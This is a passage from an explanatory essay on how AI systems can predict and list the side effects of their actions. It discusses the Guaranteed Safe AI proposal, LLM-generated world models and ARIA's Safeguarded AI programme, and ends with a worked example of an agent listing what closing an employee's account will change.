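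The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the researchers didn't test whether real users would catch the 3 cases that the agent missed. The design is still persuasive. Every change has to pass through the file system, which records it, so the list of changed files is complete without any law about what formatters do. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the system doesn't have to predict whether a program will delete something.

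The list of staged changes is complete only for files. If a program sends an email, the message has already gone out before anyone reviews the changes. The list also leaves out the consequences of those changes, such as a supplier going unpaid because someone accepted a faulty invoice.

### What Guaranteed Safe AI requires

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious use of prediction, which is to give AI systems a quantitative guarantee of safety. This requires three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides, relative to the model, either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails.

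The world model has to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and over-approximate them where feasible. These are far fewer than all side effects. To guarantee that a DNA synthesizer can't produce certain pathogens, we need a model of the machine but not of the laboratory's electricity bill. Deciding which effects are relevant is still an open-world problem, because an effect can be relevant through a law that nobody has included in the model.

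Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Their main reply is that the model should include uncertainty about itself. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step of a plan has an independent probability ε of causing a side effect that the model leaves out, then with ε at one in a thousand, the probability that a 1,000-step plan causes no such effect is only 37 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, ε must be about one in 100,000. The calculation is sound, but ε has to be estimated, because a proof within the model can't show how much the model leaves out.

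They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system could know enough to carry out one harmful plan without anyone having a model that covers every harm it might cause by accident.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is the best reason to build a world model. An engineer can find a false assumption by reading the model, which is much harder if the assumption is implicit in the training data.

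People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe under all of them. If the set is too narrow, somebody will do something outside it, but if it is wide enough to include a person who burns down the house when a lamp is lit, the robot can't prove that turning on the lamp is safe. For driverless cars, they also propose monitors that check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a backup if they don't. A monitor helps only if the car's sensors register the problem in time.

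One suggestion is to have language models write world models, which would otherwise take a great deal of human work. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested five language models on this task. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 world models produced passed checks for internal consistency, but only 28 had the same structure as the researchers' own version. For more open-ended situations, four of the five language models included only 21 to 38 per cent of the expected structure. Some of the differences may be legitimate, because one situation can have several reasonable descriptions, but a world model can clearly be consistent without being faithful. Djaffal and colleagues point out that measures such as reversibility are calculated on the world model, so an omission there changes the measured safety of an action.

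A British government agency, ARIA, has been funding research on this approach since 2024. In May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application, partly because AI had advanced faster than expected. Cybersecurity suits the method because a list of causes is easiest to check in software. Ammann also observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

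### Closing an account

A system that can't promise a complete list can still write one that it can defend. Suppose Maria is leaving a small company on Friday, and an AI agent plans to close her account that evening. (The details are invented, since the effects of closing an account vary from one product to another.)

A careless list would be: "Maria can no longer sign in. Nothing else will change." To produce a better one, the agent first has to fix what the list covers:

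- **Baseline:** what would happen if the account stayed open.
- **Vocabulary:** sign-ins, mail, files, calendar entries and scheduled jobs on the company's own systems.
- **Time horizon:** 90 days.
- **Threshold:** any change that destroys data, or that stops a person or program from doing something they did in the past 90 days.

Within those limits, it can list these effects:

| Effect | When | How the agent knows | Can someone undo it? |
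|---|---|---|---|
| Maria can't sign in | Friday evening | Direct effect | Yes, for 30 days |
| Mail to Maria goes back to the sender | From Friday evening | Mail server's rules | Only for future mail |
| Four weekly meetings disappear from colleagues' calendars | Friday evening | Maria organized them | Yes, by creating them again |
| The nightly export of invoices stops | Friday night | The job runs under Maria's account | Yes, by moving the job and rerunning it |
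| The system deletes a budget spreadsheet that six people use | Day 30 | Maria owns the file | Not after day 30 |

The columns reflect reversibility and observability, two of the properties Saisubramanian and colleagues use to classify side effects. The export deserves the most attention on Friday because people are slow to notice a job that doesn't run. If the agent had lacked the law that jobs stop when their owner's account closes, inertia would have implied that the invoices still went out.

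The agent should also distinguish the side effects that something prevents from those the agent only assumes won't happen. It can't close anyone else's account, because it has permission to close only Maria's. That limit doesn't protect her colleagues' calendars, which the calendar program changes when her account closes. The agent assumes that Maria's final salary payment will go through, because it knows of no link between her account and the payroll. It should note in the list that nobody in payroll has confirmed this.

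Finally, it should name the gaps it knows about:

- outside websites where Maria registered with her work address
- colleagues who use her password for some shared task
- two of her scripts that download further code when they run
- what customers will do when their mail comes back

The company can reduce the risk from all these gaps by suspending the account for 30 days before closing it. During that time, nobody can sign in, but the mail and files remain, and the system records every failed attempt to use the account. An overlooked job would show up in that record on the first night. But the company has to pay for a month of storage and keep the dormant account secure.

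Suspension reveals only what happens within those 30 days. Suppose the company's web address must be renewed every year, the reminder goes to Maria's email, and the next one is due in 11 months. Neither the suspension nor the 90-day list would catch this, and the website would eventually go offline. But someone who reads that the list stops at 90 days and omits outside websites has a reason to ask Maria, before she leaves on Friday, what else comes to her email address.
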